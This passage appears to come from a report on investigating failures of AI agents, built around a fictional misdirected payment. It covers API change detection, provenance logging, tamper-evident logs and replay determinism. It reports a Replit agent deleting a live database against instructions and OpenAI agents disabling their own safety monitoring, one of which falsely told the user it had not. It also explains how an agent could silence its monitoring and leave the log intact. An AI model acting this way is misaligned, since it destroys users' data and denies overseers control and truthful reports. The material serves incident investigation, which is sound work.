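A newer method uses only the reply. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but for some inputs two tokens are nearly tied and the answer switches between them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these "border inputs" in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the noise if the top tokens are tied, and disappears if they aren't.

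The method first sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples these 50 times as a reference, then repeats them later to see whether the mix of answers has changed. Over 23 days, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. They could match one change directly to a public notice from the provider, Together AI, that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

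Both methods work best when a change affects every request. If a provider secretly sends only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, most answers are genuine. Mei and colleagues designed their test for this case. They run the advertised model themselves and measure how surprising each answer is to it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

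With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. It detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the change. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79 to 99 per cent of trials, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has swapped the model. The tester needs the model's weights, so the method can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT.

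None of these tests would reliably have caught the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault. With 15 test requests a day and 0.8 per cent of traffic misrouted, the chance of at least one test request reaching a wrong server is about 11 per cent a day, and a single odd answer would prove little. The tests also help only if someone was already sampling the model before the accident, and an alarm gives the approximate date of a change but doesn't identify the component that changed. Their best use in an investigation is to check a developer's version record. If an outside monitor saw a lasting shift in a week for which the record has no entry, the investigator can ask the developer about that week.

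### Retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This addresses the worst risk, which is losing the weights, because nobody can recreate them exactly. The promise doesn't by itself give investigators access to the weights or preserve the rest of the system.

The serving software alone can make a large difference to a model's answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on six serving programs, with the same weights, settings and hardware, and a temperature of zero. On a set of maths problems, one model's score ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 per cent depending on the program. With the worst program, its answers differed from those it gave with the reference program on 27 per cent of the questions. The same model's vulnerability to prompts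 that try to bypass its safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points.

These are the extreme cases, and another model's scores on the same maths problems differed by less than a tenth of a point. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which an investigator could correct if somebody had recorded them, and partly to small numerical effects that are harder to remove.

In the payment case, an investigator who had the right weights but the wrong serving software might see the agent pay the correct account every time and conclude that the model was not at fault. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the serving software, its settings, the compiler and access to the same type of chip, and the company would have to keep its prompts, scaffold, tool descriptions and memory. Waiting until someone asks for the software is risky. Of the 200 serving programs Pape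 and colleagues counted in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without an update.

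## How can each action be traced to its source?

A version record identifies the software that was running when the fictional purchasing agent sent 48,000 euros to the wrong account. It doesn't show where the agent got the account number or who had allowed it to pay. To find out, an investigator needs the payment's provenance, which is a record of what produced the payment, from which inputs and under whose authority.

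### What to record about each tool call

Provenance starts with a full record of each tool call. Each field in that record answers a different question about the lost payment.

| Field | Question about the payment |
|---|---|
| The call as the model wrote it | Did the model choose the wrong account? |
| The call as the tool executed it | Did the account or the amount change on the way? |
| The tool's full result | What did the supplier's email say, from the first line to the last? |
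| The part of the result that entered the context | Did the model receive the line with the account number? |
| Tool version | Had the payment service changed how it reads account numbers? |
| Credentials used | Which login made the payment, and what was its limit? |
| The person or agent whose authority applied | Who asked for the payment, and could that person approve 48,000 euros? |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw | Did anyone see the account number before the money left? |
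| Times of the request, approval, execution and reply | Did the approval come before the payment? |
| State of the outside system before and after | Did the money leave, and was the wrong account already in the supplier's file? |

Suppose the supplier's real account ends in 4415 and the money went to one ending in 7702. If the model wrote 4415 and the payment service received 7702, the fault lies between them. If the model itself wrote 7702, the investigator next examines the model's input. A single call from the model can also result in two payments, because the scaffold may resend the request when the payment service is slow to answer.

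Logs need separate fields for the credentials an agent used and the person who authorized the action, because the credentials can belong to someone else. If a company gives its agent one login for all employees, a payment service's records will list the agent every time, and only the company's log can show which employee made the request. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record whether the agent accessed each tool without a login, with the user's or developer's login, or through an account it created itself.

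Some of these facts are missing from the agent's log. Ezell and colleagues describe a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots. The screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only one who knows, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such information.

Standard logging software covers only part of the table. For each tool execution, OpenTelemetry's general conventions recommend recording the tool's name, its description and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are optional. The conventions list no tool-execution field for credentials, approvals, the person whose authority applied or the state of the outside system, so a company has to add those itself. Calls to tools that a company runs from its own code may go unrecorded unless a developer adds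 the logging by hand.

### Links between the records

Each record becomes more useful if it points to the records it came from. PROV, a standard from the web standards organisation W3C, defines terms for these links. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as an email or an account number. An activity is something that happens, such as a payment call. An agent is whoever is responsible for an activity, and can be a person or a piece of software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies these terms to AI agents, where a tool call is an activity that uses earlier entities and generates a new one, the tool's output.

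The links form a graph, a network of points and arrows, which an investigator can follow backwards from the missing money:

1. The payment call generated the transfer.
2. The payment call used an account number that the model had written.
3. The account number derives from the supplier's email.
4. A call to the mail tool generated the copy of the email in the context.
5. The purchasing agent made both calls on behalf of the employee.

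The link from the account number to the email is the weakest of these. The scaffold can log that the email was in the context when the model wrote the number, but not that the model took the number from there. If 7702 appears nowhere else in the context, the email is very probably the source. If the number is also in the agent's stored memory, investigators can't tell from the text alone which of the two the model copied.

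In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works on tracing AI agents. They want every link between an action and its source to be labelled to show whether software logged it during the run, a person or a model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it, for instance by citing a source. They trust declared links least, because a cited source may not support the claim. They also distinguish between what influenced an action and what supports it. A forged email can cause a payment without justifying it, and an investigator has to establish both facts. They don't count one step following another as a link, because order alone doesn't show that the later step depended on the earlier one.

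A run with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a very large graph. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But risk isn't always visible in advance. In this case, an email fetch that looked harmless may have supplied the account number. The graph's size is also partly a problem of speed, because the paper describes systems that consult the graph while the agent is running. An investigator can build it weeks later, as long as somebody saved the records and the identifiers that connect them.

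### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry's logs already contain some of these identifiers. A trace covers a whole run, and each span covers one operation within it. Every span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and usually that of the span that started it. The payment run might look like this:

| Span | Started by | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | None | Agent run |
| 02 | 01 | Model requests the email |
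| 03 | 01 | Mail tool fetches the email |
| 04 | 01 | Model requests the payment |
| 05 | 01 | Payment tool sends the money |

Spans 02 to 05 all point to the agent run, so nothing here connects the payment to the email. The tool call identifier provides part of this connection because it appears in the model's request, in the tool's span and in the result that returns to the context. But OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the request and the result, so the identifier may survive only in the tool's span.

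Companies with sensitive data can store the texts separately, with their own access controls, and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for systems in regular use. Engineers could then read the timeline without reading customers' emails, and an investigator could still get them. However, its conventions allow the uploading software to modify the texts first and logging tools to truncate messages, so an investigator has to find out whether a saved text is the exact context or an edited copy.

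The conventions are still changing. Those for generative AI now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and notes that the new repository still marked them as in development, with no official release by 21 August. Existing logging tools are supposed to keep using the older version unless someone switches them over. Two programs in one company may therefore use different names for the same field, so the log should also record the version of the conventions used.

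### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the purchasing agent relies on a second agent to read the company's email. It asks this mail agent for the supplier's bank details and gets the reply "account ending 7702".

The trace may break at this point, because the two agents' steps stay in one trace only if the first agent passes its trace identifier to the second and the second uses it. OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing identifiers across the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, but Wang warns that not every MCP implementation follows them. Without the shared identifier, the mail agent's steps are recorded in a separate trace, and the investigator has to match the two traces by their times. This is slow and uncertain if the mail agent was serving many others in the same minute.

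The chain of authority can also break. PROV's "actedOnBehalfOf" relation would connect the mail agent to the purchasing agent and the purchasing agent to the employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that following these links to the end is the same task as finding out whose authority an action rested on. If one link is missing, an investigator can't trace that authority any further. For example, if the mail agent logs in with its own credentials, the mail server's records name only the mail agent. A good record of each delegation would also include its limits, such as permission to read emails from this supplier only, so that an investigator can tell whether the mail agent did more than the purchasing agent had asked.

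Delegation can also hide where a text came from. In the original version of the case, the purchasing agent's context holds the email, so an investigator can see that a stranger wrote the account number. With two agents, the context instead holds a short message from a colleague's software. The model has less reason to treat this message as suspicious, and the investigator can't see from the context that an outsider was the source. Only the mail agent's records link the message to the email, and those records may belong to another company.

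Even a complete set of links doesn't show which agent was responsible. Wang and colleagues note that a log can show that an agent produced a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without that message.

### Detecting changes to a log

Both a company that may be at fault and an agent with access to its own log files could alter the record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one in a system that runs on a separate machine from the agent and decides whether each tool call may go ahead. Each entry contains a sequence number, the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash:

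own hash = SHA-256(previous hash, sequence number, content)

Three entries from the payment run might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail tool returned the supplier's email | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Model requested 48,000 euros for account 7702 | 3fa1 | b86d |
| 3 | Payment service accepted the request | b86d | 19c4 |

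Now suppose someone wants the log to show that the model chose the right account:

1. The forger changes 7702 to 4415 in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets e07a, which doesn't match the stored b86d.
2. The forger replaces b86d with e07a. Entry 3 still gives b86d as the previous hash, so the mismatch moves there.
3. The forger corrects entry 3 as well, and its own hash becomes 52f9. The chain is now consistent from start to finish.
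4. The only trace of the forgery is that the chain used to end in 19c4 and now ends in 52f9. Someone can notice this only with a copy of the old final hash that the forger couldn't reach.

The outside copy is therefore essential. It also exposes deletion of the newest entries, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The system in *aiAuthZ* makes the latest hash available so that operators can copy it elsewhere, for instance to storage that blocks later changes. If they do this once a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

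A company can use a hash chain without keeping private texts forever. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each text rather than the encrypted text, so the operator can erase the text after a set period and the chain will still pass the check. An investigator who arrives later can't read the supplier's email in the log, but if the supplier still has an identical copy, its hash will match the logged one.

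### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking one entry in a long chain means recomputing every entry between it and the last outside copy. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. With four entries A, B, C and D, the root is

root = H(H(h(A), h(B)), H(h(C), h(D)))

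where h is the hash of an entry and H the hash of a pair. To prove that B is in the log, the operator supplies two values, h(A) and H(h(C), h(D)). The investigator combines them with B and checks that the result equals the root. The number of values grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a log of a million entries needs only about 20. The developer can thus prove that one payment is in the log without showing the investigator any other customer's data.

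*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points to a working example, Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can check that these logs only grow. The paper proposes anchoring the hashes of an agent's important records, such as tool calls and human approvals, on a blockchain, while the sensitive contents stay with the company. Instead of using a blockchain, the company can have a trusted service sign a hash together with the time, which proves that the record existed by then.

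Whatever the method, someone other than the operator has to hold the outside copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that a log the operator runs alone still requires trusting the operator. Judging by what their makers publish, few AI agents have even basic protection against tampering. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper evidence or signatures in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, though a system may have protections that its description leaves out.

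### An unaltered log can still be false

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody has changed an entry since the last outside copy, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded everything that happened. If the scaffold logs 4415 but sends 7702, the false entry still gets a valid hash.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's scaffold kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28. These planted cases can't show how often real logs are false, but the hash chain's failure follows from how it works, since an action that never entered the log changes no hash.

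The remedy is to compare the agent's log with a record that somebody else made of the same action. For the payment, that is the payment service's own record:

| Agent's log | Payment service's record | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 7702 | 7702 | The log is right about the account, so the question is why the model wrote that number |
| 4415 | 7702 | The number changed after the scaffold logged it, or the log is false |
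| A payment | No payment | The call failed, or the entry is an invention |
| No payment | A payment | The log is incomplete, or someone else used the agent's login |

Such checks address a real risk, since falsified tool-call records were part of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The comparison is easiest if the scaffold sends its call identifier with the payment, so that both records contain it. Otherwise the investigator has to match amounts and times, and the two clocks may not match.

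*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that it takes more evidence to show that an agent kept within its permissions than to show that it broke them. One authentic payment and a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do can show a violation. To show that the agent never made a forbidden payment, the investigator needs independent records that would have captured any such payment.

The tool provider's record is also limited, because it shows what reached the service but not why it was sent. The provider may have made the mistake, which would give it a reason to defend its own account. If the tool is the company's own database, the company holds both records, so the database's record adds little independent evidence unless a separate team or an outside backup service keeps it.

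### The agent's own account

The quickest way to find out why an agent did something is to ask it. The answer may be useful, but investigators need to check it as they would any testimony. The model produces it as it produces any other text, from whatever is in its context at the time.

In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 487 compiled from public sources. The agent had issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. An agent in this position might explain that it had overlooked the freeze, but this would sound just as plausible if the scaffold had cut the instructions out of the context before the deletion. The saved context would show whether the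 instructions were still there. The list of commands and the state of the database before and after would show what the agent destroyed, regardless of its explanation.

An agent's account can also be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases that OpenAI disclosed that October. In both, an agent weakened safety monitoring during a coding task because it took routine instructions as permission. One agent then told the user it had not removed the monitoring, although it had. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet for the behaviour, which could be an example of "benign" over-persistence.

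Anyone with access to the code can check whether a program still contains its monitoring, so this kind of false denial is easy to expose, but a user who relied on the agent's word would have had no reason to check. The case also shows a danger to the log. If an agent can switch off the software that watches it, the entries stop, but a hash chain over the earlier ones remains valid. The "heartbeat" suggested after the staged accident in Bristol would help, because an outside monitor would detect when the regular entries stopped.

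The false denial is still worth keeping as evidence about the agent's behaviour, and an investigator would want to know what was in the context when the agent produced it. The same applies to reasoning traces. According to Wang and colleagues, a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

### What public reports leave out

Outsiders rarely get any of these records. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, for events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required a source and a supporting quotation for each case and merged duplicate reports. The resulting 487 cases include real harm and demonstrations by researchers, such as EchoLeak.

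The public sources usually show what happened, who or what acted, and how the event came to light, but they contain much less information about the mechanism. The registry's field for the agent's tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. Kumar and colleagues had too little information to analyse the agent's authority, the size of financial losses or whether anyone could undo the damage.

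These gaps are in what companies disclose, and the companies may well hold more information. The registry also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went well and the news seldom covers safeguards that work. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents, which is a conflict of interest. The second person who checked the labels could also see the first person's choices. But neither problem is likely to explain why a field is empty in every record.

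The missing details matter most when there was no attacker. After an attack, researchers may have the malicious email or web page and can test it on other systems. The registry has 92 failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of them did real harm. An outsider would need the agent's context, commands and permissions to learn why failures such as the Replit database deletion happened.

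## Can the run be repeated when the same input gives different outputs?

Suppose the company in the payment case kept every record it should have. The investigator restores the purchasing agent as it was on 17 June and gives it the same invoice, and this time it pays the right account. The investigator may have restored something incorrectly, or the agent may pay the wrong account only once in fifty runs.

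Software makers use the word "replay" for several procedures, as *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on evidence from agent runs, points out. An investigator needs to keep three of them apart:

| | What happens | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | The investigator steps through the record, and the model doesn't run | What the record contains, such as the email the agent received and the account number it wrote | Whether the agent would do it again |
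| Exact re-execution | The same system runs on the same inputs and gives the identical output | That this version, with this input, produced the recorded output | How often the agent does this in ordinary use |
| Statistical re-run | The same system runs many times from the same starting point | Roughly how often the agent does this | Why it happened on this occasion |

A product advertised as having "deterministic replay" may only play back recorded outputs. For example, the deterministic mode in *NovaFabric* returns the model's stored replies, so it would give the same result even if the developer had deleted the model.

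### Why outputs vary

The most obvious source of variation is random sampling. The software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes, so an account number with a 2 per cent chance will sometimes come up. A temperature of zero removes the draw, and a fixed seed, the number that starts a random number generator, makes the random numbers the same each time. Either setting reproduces the output reliably only if the model computes the same probabilities every time, and on most servers it doesn't.

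The reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4:

- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1,000.
- In pairs, 1,000 + 4 again rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 is 8. The sum of the two is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

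The true sum is 1,012. A language model performs billions of additions for every token, and the resulting differences in its probabilities are usually tiny. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because the rest of the text can depend on which one the model picks.

The order of the additions changes because servers process many customers' requests together, in a batch, and the software splits them up in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that this is mostly wrong. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave the same result to the last bit.

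*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order of addition depends on the number of rows. If there is only one row of four numbers to add, the software gives half the row to each of two processors, which amounts to adding in pairs. If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

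Expert routing can make small differences larger. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many small networks and a router sends every token to a few of them. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to the other one, which has different weights. The recorder in *AgentReplay* (2026) saves which experts the model selected, along with the tokens and the tool delays. It is meant for comparing server speeds fairly, but an investigator could use the same data to find the first token that was routed differently.

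The hardware also affects the output, because GPUs of different generations are built to add numbers in different orders and approximate functions such as exponentials differently. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two GPUs of the same model gave identical results even at different hosting companies, but that major updates to the software libraries shifted the AI model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

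Finally, the outside world may have changed. The supplier may have taken down a web page, or the mailbox may contain new messages. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a Wikipedia service answered normally. During the replay, the service rejected the same kind of request because it had received too many.

### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much batch size can affect a model's output. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

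The difference is harmless in a biography, but in an agent's run, one different token could determine whether the agent checks the supplier's file before paying.

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the routines that add numbers with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, which is good evidence that the batch caused the earlier differences. The experiment used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence of how much other tasks would vary. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component.

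A seed would not have helped here, because there were no random draws to repeat. At higher temperatures, a seed repeats the random numbers, but the software applies them to slightly different probabilities. Zhao and colleagues point out that the software must also give each request its own random numbers, since a request can move to another place in the batch partway through.

Even a program that controls its seed can lose its place in the sequence of random numbers when it is restored from a saved state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test with a simulated tool that fails at random. The researchers saved 24 states of an agent's run and restored each one five times. The checksums matched every time, but the five copies disagreed in 17 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 22 when it failed 20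 per cent of the time. They disagreed because the saved files did not include the current position in the random sequence.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. Investigators who can set the temperature should be careful about setting it to zero. The purchasing agent ran at 0.2, and a re-run at zero would leave out the unlikely draws that may have caused the bad payment.

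### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes, which are off by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta and may reduce performance, though its developers have verified it on models from more than a dozen families. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says answers are also repeatable above temperature zero if the request uses the same seed.

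Some model developers build determinism into their own systems. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for training and serving, which help with debugging, and reports that they add almost no overhead to text generation.

Others have measured much larger slowdowns. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56 per cent. The paper suggests this may be why companies use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

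Newer methods keep the fast routines and control the conditions in which they run. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt alone, then fill up the batch with dummy entries while the model writes its answer, so the batch size never changes. Their system handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than batch-invariant serving. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues reported a still smaller slowdown. They observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because software switches between routines as the load changes. Their program finds the few values that determine which routine is used and fixes them before the server starts. Each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the modes built into vLLM and SGLang.

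The speed penalty is therefore becoming a weak reason to leave deterministic mode off, at least for the two open-weight models in that test. But these guarantees hold only for the same hardware and software, so the company still needs a complete version record. The mode also has to be on when the accident happens. If the developer switches it on afterwards, the agent may give the same answer in every re-run, but that answer may differ from the one it gave on 17 June.

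Cankaya suggests leaving the server as it is and logging the conditions instead. In his tests, ordinary serving software gave identical results whenever he fixed the type of GPU, the software, the numerical format, how several GPUs shared the work, and the batch size. The only real randomness he found came from a routine for certain compressed models. Most of these conditions stay the same for weeks, so the log needs only one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model. He also wrote a program that reproduces the exact results of four types of GPU on an ordinary processor, so an investigator might not need the original hardware.

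He tested this on rented GPUs, not on a busy commercial service. Xin and colleagues found that a result can also depend on how much of a prompt the server had already processed and stored for reuse, so a commercial provider would probably have to log more than the batch size. The extra records would be tiny compared with the texts, and they would make exact re-execution possible without slowing the service for every customer.

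### Recording a run and replaying it

An investigator can avoid much of this variation by using stored results instead of new ones. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that saves the input and output of every model and tool call an agent makes, along with the model version and settings. During a replay, the scaffold runs as usual, but each of its requests gets the recorded reply. For example, a request for the supplier's email returns the email of 17 June.

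The investigator can also replay the recording up to a chosen step and run the agent live from there. This amounts to a statistical re-run with a fixed beginning, useful for finding out whether the agent would usually have paid the wrong account after reading the email.

Stored results also prevent the replay from doing new damage. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's earlier context from its log and returns the files in its working folder to their earlier state. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, but it doesn't repeat them either. In the payment case, the recorded part of a replay wouldn't send another 48,000 euros, but the investigator would need a dummy payment service for the live part.

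Once the agent runs live, it may make a call that it never made in the original run. Suppose it searches the mailbox for the supplier's old bank details. There is no recorded result to return, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such cases. The investigator has several options, none of them perfect:

- Stop the run. The software of Luan and colleagues does this during the recorded part if a call differs from the record in its position or content. Chawla and Koul's program raises an error if the agent makes a recorded type of call more or fewer times than before, but doesn't notice if calls merely change places.
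- Search a copy of the mailbox as it was on 17 June. This gives the most faithful answer, but only if the company kept a copy.
- Search the live mailbox. It now contains the supplier's complaint about the missing money, which would warn the agent.
- Have another model invent a plausible search result. The agent's reaction may be interesting, but it is a reaction to something that never happened.

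Stopping can distort the count, even though it seems the safest choice. An agent that looks up the old bank details is less likely to pay the wrong account, so an investigator who discards the stopped runs will overestimate how often the mistake happens. Stopped runs need their own category. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, treats any outcome that depends on such a divergence as unverified.

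### When the transcript isn't what the model saw

A replay also goes wrong if the stored transcript differs from the context the model received. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding agents that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and sends a message requesting a single call. The model receives this message before it tries again, but SWE-agent saves neither the message nor the rejected reply. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps because SWE-agent had rejected a reply for this or one other reason.

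Dai and colleagues examined 365 records from five scaffolds and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. These records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept their own copy of everything that passed between the scaffold and the model. An investigator who replayed one of the 33 would give the model a context it did not have in the original run.

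Redaction can have the same effect. Chawla and Koul's recorder removes secrets before it stores anything, which protects customers. If a company's settings treat account numbers as secrets, the replayed agent will receive the supplier's email without the account number, which is the detail that matters most.

The remedy is to save each request exactly as it is sent to the model and restrict access to the saved copy. The model's provider may be able to confirm that the copy is accurate. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues compared their copy with the provider's, and the two matched byte for byte.

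### How well replay works, and what it costs to store

Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. They tried to reproduce each failure three times, at temperature zero, in two ways:

| | Restart the whole task | Replay up to the failure, then run live |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in a single attempt | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.4% | 52.4% |

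The advantage of replay was modest partly because most of these failures came early. In 71 per cent of cases, replay had only two or three recorded steps to reuse. Where it had nine or more, it did better than a restart by about 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. Reviewers checked 72 of its judgements and confirmed five mistakes, in each of which it had missed a reproduction, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

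Successful runs were no more stable. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once. So if the purchasing agent pays correctly once after the company rewrites its system prompt, that is poor evidence that the new prompt fixed anything.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether they could rebuild an agent's surroundings by rerunning its recorded commands in a fresh, isolated copy of the system. They ignored harmless differences such as time stamps, but required everything else to match. This worked for 70 of 94 runs by coding agents. The other 24 had printed values that change between runs. Coding tasks without a network connection are close to the best case, and the surroundings of an agent that uses email and a payment service would be harder to rebuild.

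Chawla and Koul report no differences in 20 replays of six recorded incidents. But they used simulated models that always give the same reply, so this shows that their recorder works but doesn't show that it could reproduce a real model's behaviour. Their overhead measurements are more informative. Recording added about 23 millionths of a second per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage, although real contexts would be much longer than those in these small examples.

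Storage depends heavily on the software. Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, gave eight agent frameworks the same tasks, which involved questions about ten documents totalling 600 kilobytes. They measured what each framework left on disk and whether someone could rebuild the exact history that the model had received at any step. These are five of the eight:

| Framework | Saved per task | Without duplicates | Exact history recoverable? |
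|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 0.50 MB | Yes |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 0.07 MB | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 0.07 MB | Yes |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 0.05 MB | No |
| SmolAgents | Nothing | – | No |

LangGraph saves the whole history again at every step, so it stored each piece of content about 13 times on average. OpenAI's software kept an equally usable history in a fifteenth of the space. At 0.07 MB per task, a million tasks would take up 70 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

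Real tasks can be much larger. In a price-quoting system that Yu and colleagues studied in actual use, the median task left 715 kilobytes of records, but one in ten left more than about 81 megabytes. None of these figures includes a copy of the company's mailbox or supplier database, which could easily be the largest part of a complete record. Still, saving storage space is a poor reason to keep none of the run's text.

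### How many re-runs are enough?

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent re-runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of runs, 50 re-runs miss it with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. An investigator who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once needs 149. Rarer behaviours need many more:

| True rate | Chance that 50 re-runs all miss it | Re-runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
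|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no re-run reproduces the failure. If an investigator sees no wrong payment in 300 re-runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance of 300 re-runs without a wrong payment would be less than 5 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of re-runs.

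Seeing the behaviour a few times gives only a rough estimate of its rate. Six wrong payments in 300 re-runs give an estimated rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. Before starting, the investigator also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. In the payment case, it should be any payment to account 7702, whatever the agent wrote before making it.

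Hundreds of runs are realistic for a short task. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 partial runs per failure to find the step at which the agent's chances of success had dropped.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If the investigator sends requests one at a time, at temperature zero, to a server with little other traffic, all 300 runs may be identical, in which case they count as one run. To learn how the agent behaves in ordinary use, the investigator has to use the original temperature and put a realistic load on the server.

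### If the failure doesn't come back

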